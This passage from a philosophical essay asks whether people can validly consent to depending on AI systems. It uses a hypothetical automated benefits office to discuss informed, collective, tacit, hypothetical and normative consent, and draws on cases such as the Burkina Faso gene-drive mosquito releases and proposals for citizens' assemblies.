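This calculation assumes that future claims resemble past ones, and it puts an upper limit only on how often the error happens, not on how bad the worst error could be. So the reply from drugs still holds after a change to the system if someone tests each new version before claimants have to use it, but it fails for harms with no known limit.

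**Consent as a waiver.** The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill reject premise 1. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), they hold that people use consent to waive specific norms, such as the norm against cutting into someone's body. A patient has to know which norm she is waiving and why, but she does not need to fully understand the operation. Likewise, a claimant who knows nothing about neural networks could waive an expectation that a caseworker will read her file.

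Her waiver could still hold if a new model did the same job. It would not cover a model that also analysed her voice on the phone line for signs of dishonesty, because she never waived any claim against that. Nor would it cover harms with no known bound: if she has waived only her claim to a human reader, she can still complain when the system ruins her. This limit is a good feature of the account, but it means the waiver makes one use of the system permissible without showing that she has accepted the whole dependence and whatever may come of it.

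**Accepting a known amount of ignorance.** People can also decide to go ahead knowing that there is something they don't know. On this view, premise 3 is wrong because how much she could lose may be what matters to the person deciding, and she can know that without being able to predict what the system will do. Suppose the office tells claimants that nobody knows how the next model will treat unusual payslips, but that a caseworker will pay any disputed claim within three days. A claimant can then decide whether she can accept a delay of up to three days.

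A promise like this still holds after the system changes, provided that somebody keeps it with every new version. Without a known bound, the reply fails because she has no limit to accept. Some bioethicists would go further. *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025) discusses Daniel Villiger's work on treatments that may change a patient so deeply that she cannot fully anticipate the consequences. It also discusses the argument that her ignorance does not necessarily invalidate her decision. But a patient who doesn't know what her changed life will feel like may still have a fair idea of the medical dangers, whereas a population facing harms that nobody can bound has no such idea of its dangers.

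**Institutions that protect people who know too little.** Etye Steinberg's *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) accepts much of the impossibility argument. It starts from AI that changes how it works over time, so that people cannot know when they agree what they are agreeing to. Steinberg calls this "radical ignorance" and observes that it also exists in settings where people do seem able to consent. Steinberg explains this by arguing that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy. This denies premise 1, at least where those institutions exist.

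A volunteer in a medical trial may know little about the drug, but an ethics committee has reviewed the study, the researchers must stop it if injury looks likely, and the volunteer can leave. A benefits office could offer similar protections by having an independent body test each new AI model, with the power to order the office to return to the previous one.

Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance does not reduce a person's autonomy in making a decision but can undermine her consent. If he is right, an institution might protect claimants' autonomy well and still leave their consent as defective as before. Steinberg could reply that how much a person needs to know depends on what the institution does for her. That seems right for ordinary errors, since people routinely rely on safety inspectors without reading their reports.

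Steinberg's reply works best of the four for a system that changes, because the protection continues after the person has agreed. It also works for harms of unknown size if the institution can stop them in time. Otherwise, the institution cannot give people the protection that was supposed to make up for their ignorance. The impossibility argument is therefore weak against a benefits system that someone tests and backs with a guarantee, but strong against a general system whose worst effects nobody can limit. For systems in between, the argument's strength depends largely on how far experts can evaluate them.

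### When people cannot refuse

Even if every claimant received a clear account of the system, passed a test on it and knew exactly how likely it was to misread her payslip, she would still have to use it.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider the lack of a reasonable alternative a more serious obstacle to consent than opacity. They describe several ways this can happen. A service may have only one provider, as when a court uses a risk assessment tool on a defendant. Every provider in a sector may use automated systems. Or the alternative may be impractical to reach, such as a public school without algorithmic admissions that is too far away for a child to attend. People who are poor or marginalised are likely to have fewer alternatives, so they are more likely to face systems to which they have not validly consented.

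Better explanations might help the claimant spot an error and challenge it, which would matter a lot to her, but they would not give her an alternative to the system.

The lack of a reasonable alternative undermines consent most clearly when the party asking for consent has removed the alternatives. A patient with a burst appendix has no good alternative to surgery, yet most people think she can consent to it. One difference is that the surgeon did not take away her other options, whereas the benefits office closed its own counter and then asked claimants to agree to what was left. The office therefore has a poor claim to rely on their agreement. The case is less clear when a whole sector has automated and no single firm is responsible, although refusing may harm the person just as much.

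The example of the failing advice line left open whether the subscribers who quit over the higher fee did so voluntarily. Those who left at $25 probably did, since paying $5 more than they thought the service was worth would not have been a great hardship for most of them. But if only one AI service remains and it changes its terms a year later, their earlier choice is poor evidence that they consent to the new terms.

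Sometimes people can refuse but don't know it. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a malaria vaccine study in Mali in which 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural participants understood that taking part was voluntary. Similarly, a benefits office that keeps a paper form could truthfully tell a reviewer that its AI system is optional, even if claimants don't know the form exists. The reviewer should ask how many claimants know about the form and what happened to the last few people who used it.

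A reviewer can often settle whether consent is voluntary by finding out what happens to people who refuse, so it makes sense to check this before spending months on comprehension tests. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimise automated decisions only where the stakes are low, if at all, because people can then reasonably go without the service. The claimant cannot go without the money for her rent as a shopper can go without a discount that an algorithm sets.

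### What to do when consent fails

Levinson and Pozen group the possible legal responses into four kinds: lowering the standard for what counts as consent, abandoning consent, strengthening the rules that protect it, and changing the background conditions in which people give it. The benefits office could use any of the four.

Defining consent down means lowering the standard, so the office would treat the ticked box as enough. By that standard, most of the older participants in Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's study consented to give up a kidney. This approach requires almost nothing of the office, but it passes the system's risks to the claimant, as Green feared company lawyers would do.

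Abandoning consent is more honest. The office would stop asking for agreement and justify the system in some other way. Spector-Bagdady and London recommend something like this for software that warns hospital staff when a patient has a high risk of sepsis. Neither the patient nor the clinician can usually opt out of these warnings, so hospitals should justify them with evidence that they are safe, effective and fair. Spector-Bagdady and London would keep consent for uses that patients can really choose, such as talking to a mental health chatbot before booking therapy.

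Good results do not resolve every complaint, though. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a person who would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does. That skill does not entitle the person to take over the friend's bank account. Even if a benefits system is accurate, claimants could still ask who gave the provider its power over them, and a vote might settle that question better than an error rate would.

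The county could strengthen the rules by requiring a plain notice, a separate click for the terms and a new agreement whenever the model changes. These measures would help some people, but they would take up everyone's time. If the model changed four times a year and each renewal took ten minutes, 40,000 claimants would together spend nearly 27,000 hours a year on renewals. Anyone who clicked "I do not agree" would still lose her housing support.

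Levinson and Pozen expect reforms of this kind to fail in most areas of law if legislators change nothing else, because the problems with consent come largely from unequal power, missing information and a lack of real choice. The claimant's case fits that diagnosis well. She needs a change in her circumstances, such as enough caseworkers to decide claims by hand for people who ask.

That would be expensive, and Levinson and Pozen warn that changing background conditions involves trade-offs between kinds of consent. For example, taxpayers who never agreed to fund a second service would have to pay for it. But it would make the stronger rules worth having, because a claimant who disliked what she read in the notice could take her payslips to a caseworker.

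## When a group's decision is offered in place of each person's consent

The claimant cannot reasonably refuse the benefits system on her own, but the county might say that claimants agreed to it together. Perhaps it held a vote, or convened a panel of claimants that recommended the system. Collective consent is a group's authorisation, reached by a procedure that combines its members' attitudes. When a county relies on it, a reviewer has to find out what the group had the power to authorise and how its decision affects the members who said no.

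### One person's veto and the majority's power

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that consent in medicine gives patients a veto, so a patient with no medical training can refuse a treatment that many experts favour. But if each of the 40,000 claimants had a veto over the benefits system, and only one in 1,000 used it, there would be 40 vetoes, any one of which would stop the system for everybody.

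Some of those 40 might have excellent reasons, but requiring everyone's agreement protects the existing arrangement, which not everyone agreed to either. If one person preferred the old counter, claimants who had waited months there would have to keep waiting. Someone who didn't mind the new system could threaten to block it unless the county paid her. The office would also struggle to list everyone whose agreement it needed, because the claimants' children and next year's claimants will depend on the system too.

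Majority rule avoids these problems but creates another. Suppose the system pays 39,000 claimants faster than the counter did, but regularly misreads the payslips of the other 1,000, who have several jobs. If everyone votes for what suits them, the system wins easily. The 39,000 may have waived their own claims against the office, but no majority is large enough to waive the claims of the other 1,000.

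### When a vote amounts to consent

A group can consent in the strict sense when the claim belongs to the group. If a village owns a forest in common, no villager can permit logging alone, but the village can, through whatever procedure its members recognise. A vote can also bind people who joined an association knowing that it decides by majority. The claimants fit neither case, because each has her own claim to the correct payment and became one of the 40,000 because she needed help with her rent. Some would answer that she accepted the county's procedures by living there, but this appeals to tacit consent, which people supposedly give through their conduct, and needs its own defence.

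A vote can still give a decision authority. People who voted against a tax have to pay it, because the legislature had the right to impose it whether or not they consented. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, calls this kind of authority legitimacy and describes it as a widespread belief that those who hold power use it rightfully. Without that belief, he argues, compliance depends on surveillance and the threat of force. But good publicity could produce the belief, so a reviewer also needs to ask whether it is justified. That means asking whether the people affected had a vote, whether the vote could have gone the other way, and whether the losing side kept any protection.

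The difference between consent and legitimacy matters most when something goes wrong. Unlike someone who accepted the risk, a claimant who was outvoted keeps her full complaint. She may have to accept that the counter has closed, but when the system misreads her payslip, the office cannot answer her complaint by saying that the group voted for the system.

### Letting a minority block an option

There are alternatives to majority rule and a veto for everyone. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to collective consent. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The procedure then produces a list of options that have the group's consent. The list may contain every option or none, and somebody chooses from it later. Dong and colleagues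 say that readers may substitute "approval" for "consent" throughout. "Approval" is the safer reading, because the procedure filters out options that are hard to defend but does not waive anyone's claims.

They give three reasons to exclude an option. Too few people may approve of it, although how many is enough depends on the decision. It may burden a minority disproportionately. Or there may be a clearly better option. If everyone approves of one plan, the group should not consent to another that some people reject.

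For the protection of minorities, they propose a rule called the Disapproval Veto Core, which builds on the economist Hervé Moulin's idea that a group's blocking power should be proportional to its size. Take a group S in an electorate of *n* voters, and write |S| for the number of people in the group. The group blocks an option *c* if both of these conditions hold:

- Everyone in S disapproves of *c*.
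- The share of all options that everyone in S ranks above *c* is greater than 1 − |S|/*n*.

Suppose ten claimants vote on five ways to run the benefits office. The county could keep the counter, have the AI system sort files for caseworkers, let it decide claims unless someone asks for a caseworker, let it decide claims with a human appeal, or let it decide everything with no human involved. Three claimants disapprove of the fully automatic option and rank it last, so they prefer four of the five options to it, a share of 0.8. A group of three can block an option if this share exceeds 1 − 3/10, or 0.7, so they block it even if the other seven approve of it. If only two people objected, they could not block it, because their threshold would be 0.8 and their share would only equal it.

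Now suppose the county offers only two options, adopting the fully automatic system or rejecting it. Objectors can rank only one option above adoption, a share of 0.5 of the options, so they need more than half the voters to block it. The three objectors lose their veto because the county offered fewer options, even though their objections haven't changed.

The Disapproval Veto Core sets no minimum level of support, so an unpopular option can pass if its opponents cannot agree on a better one. When Dong and colleagues applied it to surveys from nine political elections, at least one candidate without majority approval passed every time. They favour a variant, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who approve of the option, rather than by the whole electorate. Under this variant, an option can pass only if at least half the voters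 approve of it.

The table shows how many of ten voters must disapprove of an option and rank it last to block it when the rest approve of it. These figures and those in the examples are derived from the definitions, and Dong and colleagues do not report them.

| Options on the ballot | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |

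With ten options and the approval-weighted rule, one person can again block something that nine others want. This would hardly matter among 40,000 claimants, because each person would have a veto only if there were about as many options as voters.

Padding the ballot is a more realistic worry. Suppose the county adds a sixth option, to pay no housing support. The three objectors like this even less than the fully automatic system. They now prefer four of the six options to that system, a share of about 0.67, below their threshold of 0.7. They therefore lose their veto under the Disapproval Veto Core because of an option that nobody wanted. Under the approval-weighted rule, it would take two such options to remove their veto.

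The choice of electorate can do the same. If all 400,000 adults in the county vote, instead of only the 40,000 claimants, the claimants are a tenth of the voters. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, they could then block an option they all ranked last only if the ballot had at least eleven options. A reviewer therefore needs to know who could vote, who wrote the ballot and what they left off it. Claimants who might have designed a better system gain little from a vote in which they can only accept or reject the county's.

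Real preferences produce these conflicts too. CoVal, a dataset that OpenAI published in January 2026, records how people ranked four AI responses to ethical questions and which responses they found unacceptable. Dong and colleagues tested 319 of these cases. In 50 of them, at least one response passed a simple majority threshold even though a minority could have blocked it under the Disapproval Veto Core.

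The method assumes that voters answer honestly, although someone could gain blocking power by marking an option she merely dislikes as unacceptable. It also doesn't check whether voters are informed. It would count the students who agreed to hand over their first-born child to a fictitious social network as approving the terms. A good voting rule can therefore protect a minority only if its members have been told enough to know what they object to.

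### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have perhaps the best established claim to decide as a group. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises the standard of free, prior and informed consent. According to *Principles for ethical research in the Himalayas*, consent is free if nobody coerces or manipulates the community, prior if it comes before any work begins, and informed if the community receives accessible information about the aims, methods, risks and benefits. The consent process should also continue after the community first says yes.

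The standard of free, prior and informed consent developed to protect indigenous self-determination when outsiders wanted to develop land (George, Kuiken and Delborne, 2019, *Articulating ‘free, prior and informed consent’ (FPIC) for engineered gene drives*). A people that holds its land in common can consent as a group in the strict sense, and it has its own institutions for deciding. The benefits claimants have neither a common claim nor a council, so calling their vote free, prior and informed consent would not give it the same force.

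Even for indigenous peoples, the power to refuse is uncertain. Under the declaration, states may not relocate them without their consent. For projects on their land, states must consult them in order to obtain consent, but people disagree about whether a state may proceed after a refusal. George and colleagues warn that, without an explicit framework, the standard could be reduced to a narrow consultation that gives communities little formal power. They want communities to share power with developers and to give or withhold consent repeatedly as the work proceeds.

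*Local Spatialized Knowledge of Threats to Forest Conservation* gives a small example, from Ghana, of a refusal that worked. Researchers wanted to map what local people knew about their forests. They explained the purpose at community meetings and gave leaders 14 days to decide. Some communities did not want certain places, such as sacred sites, to be included, so the researchers left them off the maps. It probably helped that a map with gaps is still useful. But the leaders gave their answer through a forest guard, and some communities may have found it awkward to refuse him outright.

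A community's agreement also does not have to replace individual consent. The protocol for *Local indicators of climate change impacts* requires researchers to obtain consent from the organisations that represent communities, then from each village and from the people they work with. A county could similarly hold a vote to authorise the parts of the benefits system that nobody can refuse alone, and let each claimant decide separately about anything she could refuse without losing money, such as letting the system analyse her voice.

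### Community agreement to modified mosquitoes

A villager cannot opt out of a mosquito release, because nobody can control where the insects fly. Researchers who hope to use genetically modified mosquitoes against malaria have therefore had to work out how a whole community could agree to a release. Some are developing gene drives, genetic elements that an unusually large share of offspring inherit, so that a trait can spread through a wild population.

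Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research*, discuss World Health Organization guidance that treats individual consent as inappropriate for open releases unless the researchers also collect samples or data from people. The guidance calls for "community authorisation" instead. The workshop's participants preferred "community agreement" because "consent" suggested individual rights. They were right to avoid the word, since a village's agreement does not show that each villager has consented.

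The best documented case is the village of Bana in Burkina Faso, which had about 759 inhabitants according to *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*. In July 2019, the country's health research institute released about 6,400 genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes there for Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium. The mosquitoes had no gene drive, but the release was a step towards later work with gene drives. The researchers wanted to learn how long the males survived and how far they flew.

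*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) describes the agreement from the project's side. The team studied how the village made decisions, drew up a list of representatives with the villagers, and presented it for confirmation at a community-wide meeting. The chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council signed for Bana. Auditors appointed by the project interviewed women, young people and members of ethnic minorities, who said they accepted these representatives.

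The researchers spent years using pictures, meetings and a play to explain to villagers that the male mosquitoes were modified and sterile, how the release would work, and that it would not reduce malaria. Four months before the release, they surveyed the village's households, usually by interviewing the head. Of 148 people, 138 said that the mosquitoes were not dangerous and 143 agreed to the research. This is good evidence that the four signatories had not agreed to something that most households opposed. The evidence that people understood the plan is weaker, because only 76 of 126 could describe it as a release of males that would have no offspring.

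*Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment* reports accusations that the signatories did not understand what they were signing, and quotes a village representative who said the researchers "didn't tell us about the risks, only the advantages". It responds that the project's survey at least partly contradicts these claims. But the survey cannot settle the complaint about risks, because people who had heard only about advantages would also say the mosquitoes were not dangerous. Pare Toe and colleagues say the information sheet covered potential risks. An independent survey that asked villagers to name a risk would have been more convincing.

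People in Bana could refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes in their houses, but only the village as a whole could refuse the release. Pare Toe and colleagues report that nobody raised the question of individual freedom over the release, and they suggest that the group's decision took precedence there. That may be a fair account of local custom, but people may also find it hard to raise an objection when no procedure exists for acting on it.

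On 11 August 2025, the project released modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive in another village, Souroukoudingan. Target Malaria says that the national biosafety and environmental agencies had approved the release in July and that the communities at its field sites had agreed. A week after the release, the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the project across the country. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reported that officials had sealed the mosquito facilities and would destroy the remaining samples.

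Accounts of the reasons for the halt differ. Seneweb reported that the ministry had given none. According to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, the authorities cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, describes a disinformation campaign before the halt and says the government cited a lack of public support. Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* also points to the military government's efforts to reduce foreign influence. These explanations are compatible, but they make it hard to tell whether the ministry stopped a project that lacked local agreement or overrode agreement that local people had really given.

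A village's agreement need not bind the rest of the country, because other people may have an interest in what the village permits. Thizy and colleagues found it difficult to say who belongs to the relevant community when gene-drive mosquitoes are meant to spread. Workshop participants suggested that people at the release site and people in the wider monitoring area might need different forms of agreement. With AI, the affected group can be scattered from the start. A provider that updates one model may change benefits systems in several counties at once, and a vote by claimants in one county would cover only that county's system.

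The ministry was able to end the project eleven days after the release because the villagers did not yet depend on the mosquitoes for protection. It would be much harder to recall a gene drive that had spread through the wild population, or to replace a benefits system after the counter had closed. UA.News reports that nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild and that Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Communities therefore still have time to refuse before it becomes difficult to do so.

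### Citizens' assemblies and public input on AI

The team in Bana could try to inform most households, but this would be difficult with 40,000 claimants and impossible with a whole country. A citizens' assembly informs a sample instead. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then use a lottery to choose 30 to 200 of those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from and question experts, deliberate, and make recommendations. A large assembly might have 100 members and meet for 20 days.

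Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies" to decide whether organisations may collect people's data or use it to train AI models. Companies could present their case alongside regulators and campaigners, and the members could negotiate conditions or refuse. Kyi and colleagues use two imagined cases to show how the assemblies would work, but they did not test the assemblies with real participants.

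Assemblies have a track record in other areas of policy. Kyi and colleagues cite research which found that members deliberate well, can overcome polarisation and are hard for elites to manipulate. Members also have far more time to learn than most voters. If an assembly of 100 claimants studied the benefits system for 20 days and supported it, their support would be much better evidence than 40,000 ticked boxes.

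The assembly's approval still would not be the informed consent of the other 39,900 people. They would know no more about the system, and many might never hear that the assembly had met. They also did not appoint its members, who were chosen by lottery. The assembly gives them a reason to believe that people in a similar position found the system acceptable, which is useful evidence about the system, but they have not authorised it themselves.

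A sample can also miss the people with the most to lose. Suppose 400 of the 40,000 claimants (1%) have an unusual mix of jobs that the system handles badly. A purely random assembly of 100 would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. Kyi and colleagues suggest selecting members by more than the usual demographic traits and letting some groups make their own decisions. That helps if the organisers know which groups are at risk, but in this case they would need to test the system first to find out. Someone with three jobs may also turn down the invitation because she has no time, so the proposal to pay members and provide childcare matters as much as random selection.

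Public input on AI has so far mostly concerned how AI systems should behave. Kyi and colleagues mention assemblies, organised with Anthropic and OpenAI, that discussed what the public wants from AI. The people who ranked responses for CoVal told OpenAI which answers they found unacceptable. This information can improve a system, but a person who helps choose a chatbot's answers has not agreed that the chatbot should replace her benefits office.

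Abiri wants the public to write binding rules for AI developers, not just offer suggestions that a company could ignore. He starts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training its models to follow a written list of principles, and argues that a company that writes such a list makes political choices on everyone's behalf. He would have citizens draft the list instead, through assemblies, public hearings and online consultations, and require developers to use it when they train any frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction.

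Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment and assumes that the training method works as its developers claim. He accepts that, even if it does, clear principles do little to explain a model's particular decisions. The claimant might know that the system's rules required it to treat her fairly and still not know why it returned her payslip. Citizens could also write good rules for AI systems without deciding whether a benefits office should depend on one.

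Most assemblies are weakest in their power to refuse, because their decisions are often not binding. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews the recommendations and reports to the government, which may reject them. If the county can install its system whatever the members say, it has consulted them and should not call the result consent. A reviewer can ask the county to state in writing, before the first meeting, what it will do if the assembly refuses. The date of that meeting also matters, because if the county has already let its caseworkers go, the assembly faces the same choice as the woman at the screen, and a refusal would put everyone's rent at risk.

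## When people are said to agree by using a system, or said to be willing if asked

Even if the ticked box is worthless and nobody held a vote, the county can still argue that the claimants consented to the benefits system by using it, or that they would consent if someone explained it properly. It could also argue that refusing would be wrong, so a refusal would not count. Philosophers developed these arguments mainly to explain how governments could have authority over people who never expressly agreed to obey them.

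### Consent by using the road

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that only a person's own consent could subject him to a government, and that a father could not consent on behalf of his children. Most people never expressly agree to be governed, so Locke argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws. He thought owning land was enough, and so was lodging somewhere for a week or "travelling freely on the highway".

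By that standard, the claimant consents whenever she logs on. But Locke's tacit consent is too limited for the county's purposes, because the obligation lasts only while a person enjoys the benefits. A landowner who has consented only tacitly can sell his land and join another commonwealth. A foreigner has to obey the laws while he stays, but he does not become a member of the society. Similarly, logging on might oblige the claimant to follow the office's rules about honest applications, but it would not show that she had accepted any change the provider later made to the system.

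Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared saying that the peasant consents by staying to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. The claimant would lose her rent rather than her life by leaving, but she didn't choose to depend on the system either.

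The only evidence of the claimant's tacit consent is that she kept using the system, and she would have done that whether or not she agreed. A defender of Locke could answer that people often make real agreements because their alternatives are bad. A man who takes a dull job to avoid poverty has still agreed to do it. But he signed a contract, which everyone understood as an agreement.

Hume also argued that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice. He thought most people believe they were born owing allegiance to their government, so it is absurd to infer a choice they would deny making. By the same argument, a claimant who uses the AI system because she believes the office requires it has not tacitly consented, even if she has enough savings to manage without the benefit.

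Hume called consent the best foundation for government but thought it had very seldom existed. His closest example of real tacit consent is a foreigner who learns about a country's ruler and laws before settling there. A firm that studies an AI provider's test results and compares it with rival providers before signing up is in a similar position.

### When continued use can count as an answer

The philosopher A. John Simmons gives an ordinary example of tacit consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). A chairman tells his board that he is moving the next meeting and asks for objections. The members say nothing, and their silence counts as consent because they all know he has asked them a question.

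Simmons uses such cases to work out when silence or inaction amounts to consent. People must know that their consent is at issue. They need a clear and reasonably easy way to refuse, with enough time to use it, and refusing must not be extremely damaging to them. He concludes that merely living in a country does not meet these conditions, since nobody offers residents a choice that they could make by staying.

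Now suppose that an AI service's terms treat anyone who keeps using it after a model change as having accepted the new model.

| User | Aware that use counts as consent? | A clear way to refuse? | A bearable cost of refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who asks a chatbot for recipes | Yes, if he sees a notice before the change | Yes, he can close his account | Yes, he has cookbooks |
| A firm that uses AI for its bookkeeping | Probably, if someone reads its contracts | Yes, if the old model stays available while it moves | Only if moving is quick and cheap enough |
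| A caseworker whose software adds AI summaries by default | No, if the only notice is a release note | No, if managers control the settings | Not if she would miss her quota |
| The housing claimant | Perhaps not | No | No |

Continued use can therefore be good evidence of consent for the man with the cookbooks. A provider could strengthen that evidence by announcing the change a month ahead, explaining that continued use will count as agreement, and letting people keep the old model until the change. The firm's use becomes weaker evidence over time if leaving becomes too difficult.

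It is also difficult to say that people who arrive later have agreed. Hume observed that if a whole generation left at once and another replaced it, as with silkworms and butterflies, the new one could choose its own government. Since people come and go one at a time, newcomers mostly have to conform to what they find. New claimants also join the benefits system one at a time, so they never get to decide on it together. Locke thought that people born under a government do consent, but separately as each comes of age, so nobody notices. The county could make consent explicit by asking each new claimant when she first applies, but her answer would mean little unless she could say no and still receive the benefit.

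### What people would have agreed to

Hypothetical consent is the consent people would give under stated conditions, whether or not they have given any. Doctors use something like it when they ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted. The county might likewise say that claimants would have accepted the AI system if there had been time to explain it.

John Rawls made the best-known use of hypothetical agreement in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life. Because any of them might turn out to be poor, each has a reason to reject principles that sacrifice the poor. Rawls used this agreement to work out which principles are fair, and did not claim that real people had made it. He thought it should matter to them because they already accept the conditions built into it, or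 could be persuaded to.

The system misreads the payslips of claimants who have several jobs. People who did not know whether they would be among those claimants would probably insist that a caseworker check such claims. This is a good reason to provide the check, but it does not show that any claimant has authorised the system.

Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday a man would have sold a painting for $100 because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. A buyer cannot force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to that price on Monday.

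Dworkin also imagines a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. The player who expects to win refuses to throw in the hand. The others can say he would have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed it beforehand, but this imagined agreement does not bind him. Their real argument, which they could have made directly, is that throwing in the hand is obviously fair. When the county says that claimants would have accepted its system, a reviewer can ask why they would have and judge those reasons on their merits.

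David Enoch defends a more limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two things people value about autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own life, which hypothetical consent cannot provide. Non-alienation is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments, and what someone would consent to can matter to it even if nobody asks her. For example, a blood transfusion may conflict with an unconscious patient's religious commitments although she cannot make decisions.

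Suppose the county can choose between two equally accurate systems. One reads only payslips and tenancy papers, while the other searches bank records for signs that a claimant has a partner living with her. If claimants would find the second system degrading, the county has a reason to avoid it, even before anyone objects. But if claimants would accept the first system when asked, that does not mean they have given the county permission to use it. Enoch can therefore agree with Dworkin that a hypothetical contract binds nobody and still think that hypothetical consent matters.

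### Somebody has to evaluate the system first

A doctor with an unconscious patient usually knows the risks of the treatment but not what the patient would say about them. A benefits office may know neither the risks of its AI system nor what claimants would say about them. It needs to learn those risks before it can predict what informed claimants would accept.

Suppose a survey finds that claimants would accept up to 5 in 100 claims being wrongly returned to get a decision in two days instead of four weeks. Most of them would probably accept the system if an auditor found that it wrongly returns 2 in 100, but they would not if the auditor found 8. If nobody has measured the error rate, saying that "an informed claimant would accept the system" means little more than that she would accept it if it were good enough.

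The survey is still useful because it shows how many errors people would accept for a faster decision, which an auditor doesn't learn by measuring errors. But it cannot replace the audit, and an average from the audit may not be enough. If each of the 40,000 claimants makes one claim, an overall error rate of 2 in 100 could mean about 1.3 in 100 for most people and 30 in 100 for the 1,000 people with several jobs, who would refuse by the survey's standard.

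Hypothetical consent therefore does not solve the problem that people cannot evaluate the system. It can help when experts can evaluate a system that ordinary people cannot, because the experts can supply the facts. But if even experts cannot establish an upper limit on the harm a general AI system might do, nobody can say what people would decide if they knew that limit.

### Whether refusing could be wrong

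In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund proposes another basis for authority, which he calls normative consent. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells a passenger to help the injured, but the passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund argues that because it is wrong for the passenger to refuse, his refusal is void, and he has the same duty to follow her instructions as if he had agreed to.

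The case for a duty to accept an AI system is strongest for people whose refusal would endanger others. Suppose good trials show that an AI monitor detects sepsis hours earlier than nurses do and saves lives. A doctor who ignores its warnings because she dislikes computers wrongs her patients, so the hospital need not leave them unprotected just because she refuses.

But her duty to use the monitor is not a duty to depend on it. Her patients would be safer if the hospital kept teaching nurses to recognise sepsis themselves, because the monitor might fail. A duty to depend on it would require more unusual circumstances, such as a clinic so short of money that keeping a human alternative would cause more deaths than it prevented.

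It is harder still to find such a duty for the claimant. Suppose the county could hire another caseworker for $6,000 a month to decide about 300 claims by hand. Spread over 40,000 claimants, that is 15 cents each a month. The cost her request imposes on other people seems too small to make it wrong for her to ask for a caseworker. If every claimant insisted on one, the delays could be serious, but the office could then limit the number of claims decided by hand rather than treat all refusals as void.

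The passenger's duty also ends when the rescuers arrive, whereas claimants may depend on the benefits system for years. And showing that it is wrong to refuse an AI system requires good evidence about what the system does. Before the sepsis trials, the doctor who ignored the monitor might have been more careful than one who followed it.

Critics of Estlund can also deny that a wrongful refusal is void. A man who promised to give his sister blood and then backs out may be treating her badly, but nobody is entitled to take his blood by force. Estlund can reply that his argument is about the authority to give orders, not about permission to interfere with someone's body. The plane crash example can also be explained more simply. The passenger already has a duty to help the injured, and following the attendant is the best way to do it, so the idea of consent may add nothing. If so, a reviewer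 should ask what people owe one another, without claiming that anyone has agreed.

### Reliance that people would endorse on reflection

The AI company Anthropic applies a hypothetical standard to people's reliance on its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training the models, describes how the company wants them to behave. It says that Claude should not encourage excessive reliance on itself when this isn't in a person's genuine interest, and that acceptable forms of reliance "are those that a person would endorse on reflection".

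Anthropic's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn to write it. The situation changes if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

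Anthropic uses the standard to limit what its product should do, not to claim that users are bound by an agreement they never made, so Dworkin's objection does not count against this use. The standard seems to protect something close to Enoch's non-alienation. For example, a programmer on a deadline can endorse relying on Claude for code without giving up anything she cares about.

The standard is hard to apply, though. A student and a professional may send the same request, and Claude has to respond without knowing much about either. Anthropic also describes Claude as central to its commercial success, so it has an interest in finding that people would endorse relying on Claude. The company acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. An outside reviewer would therefore need evidence from actual users.

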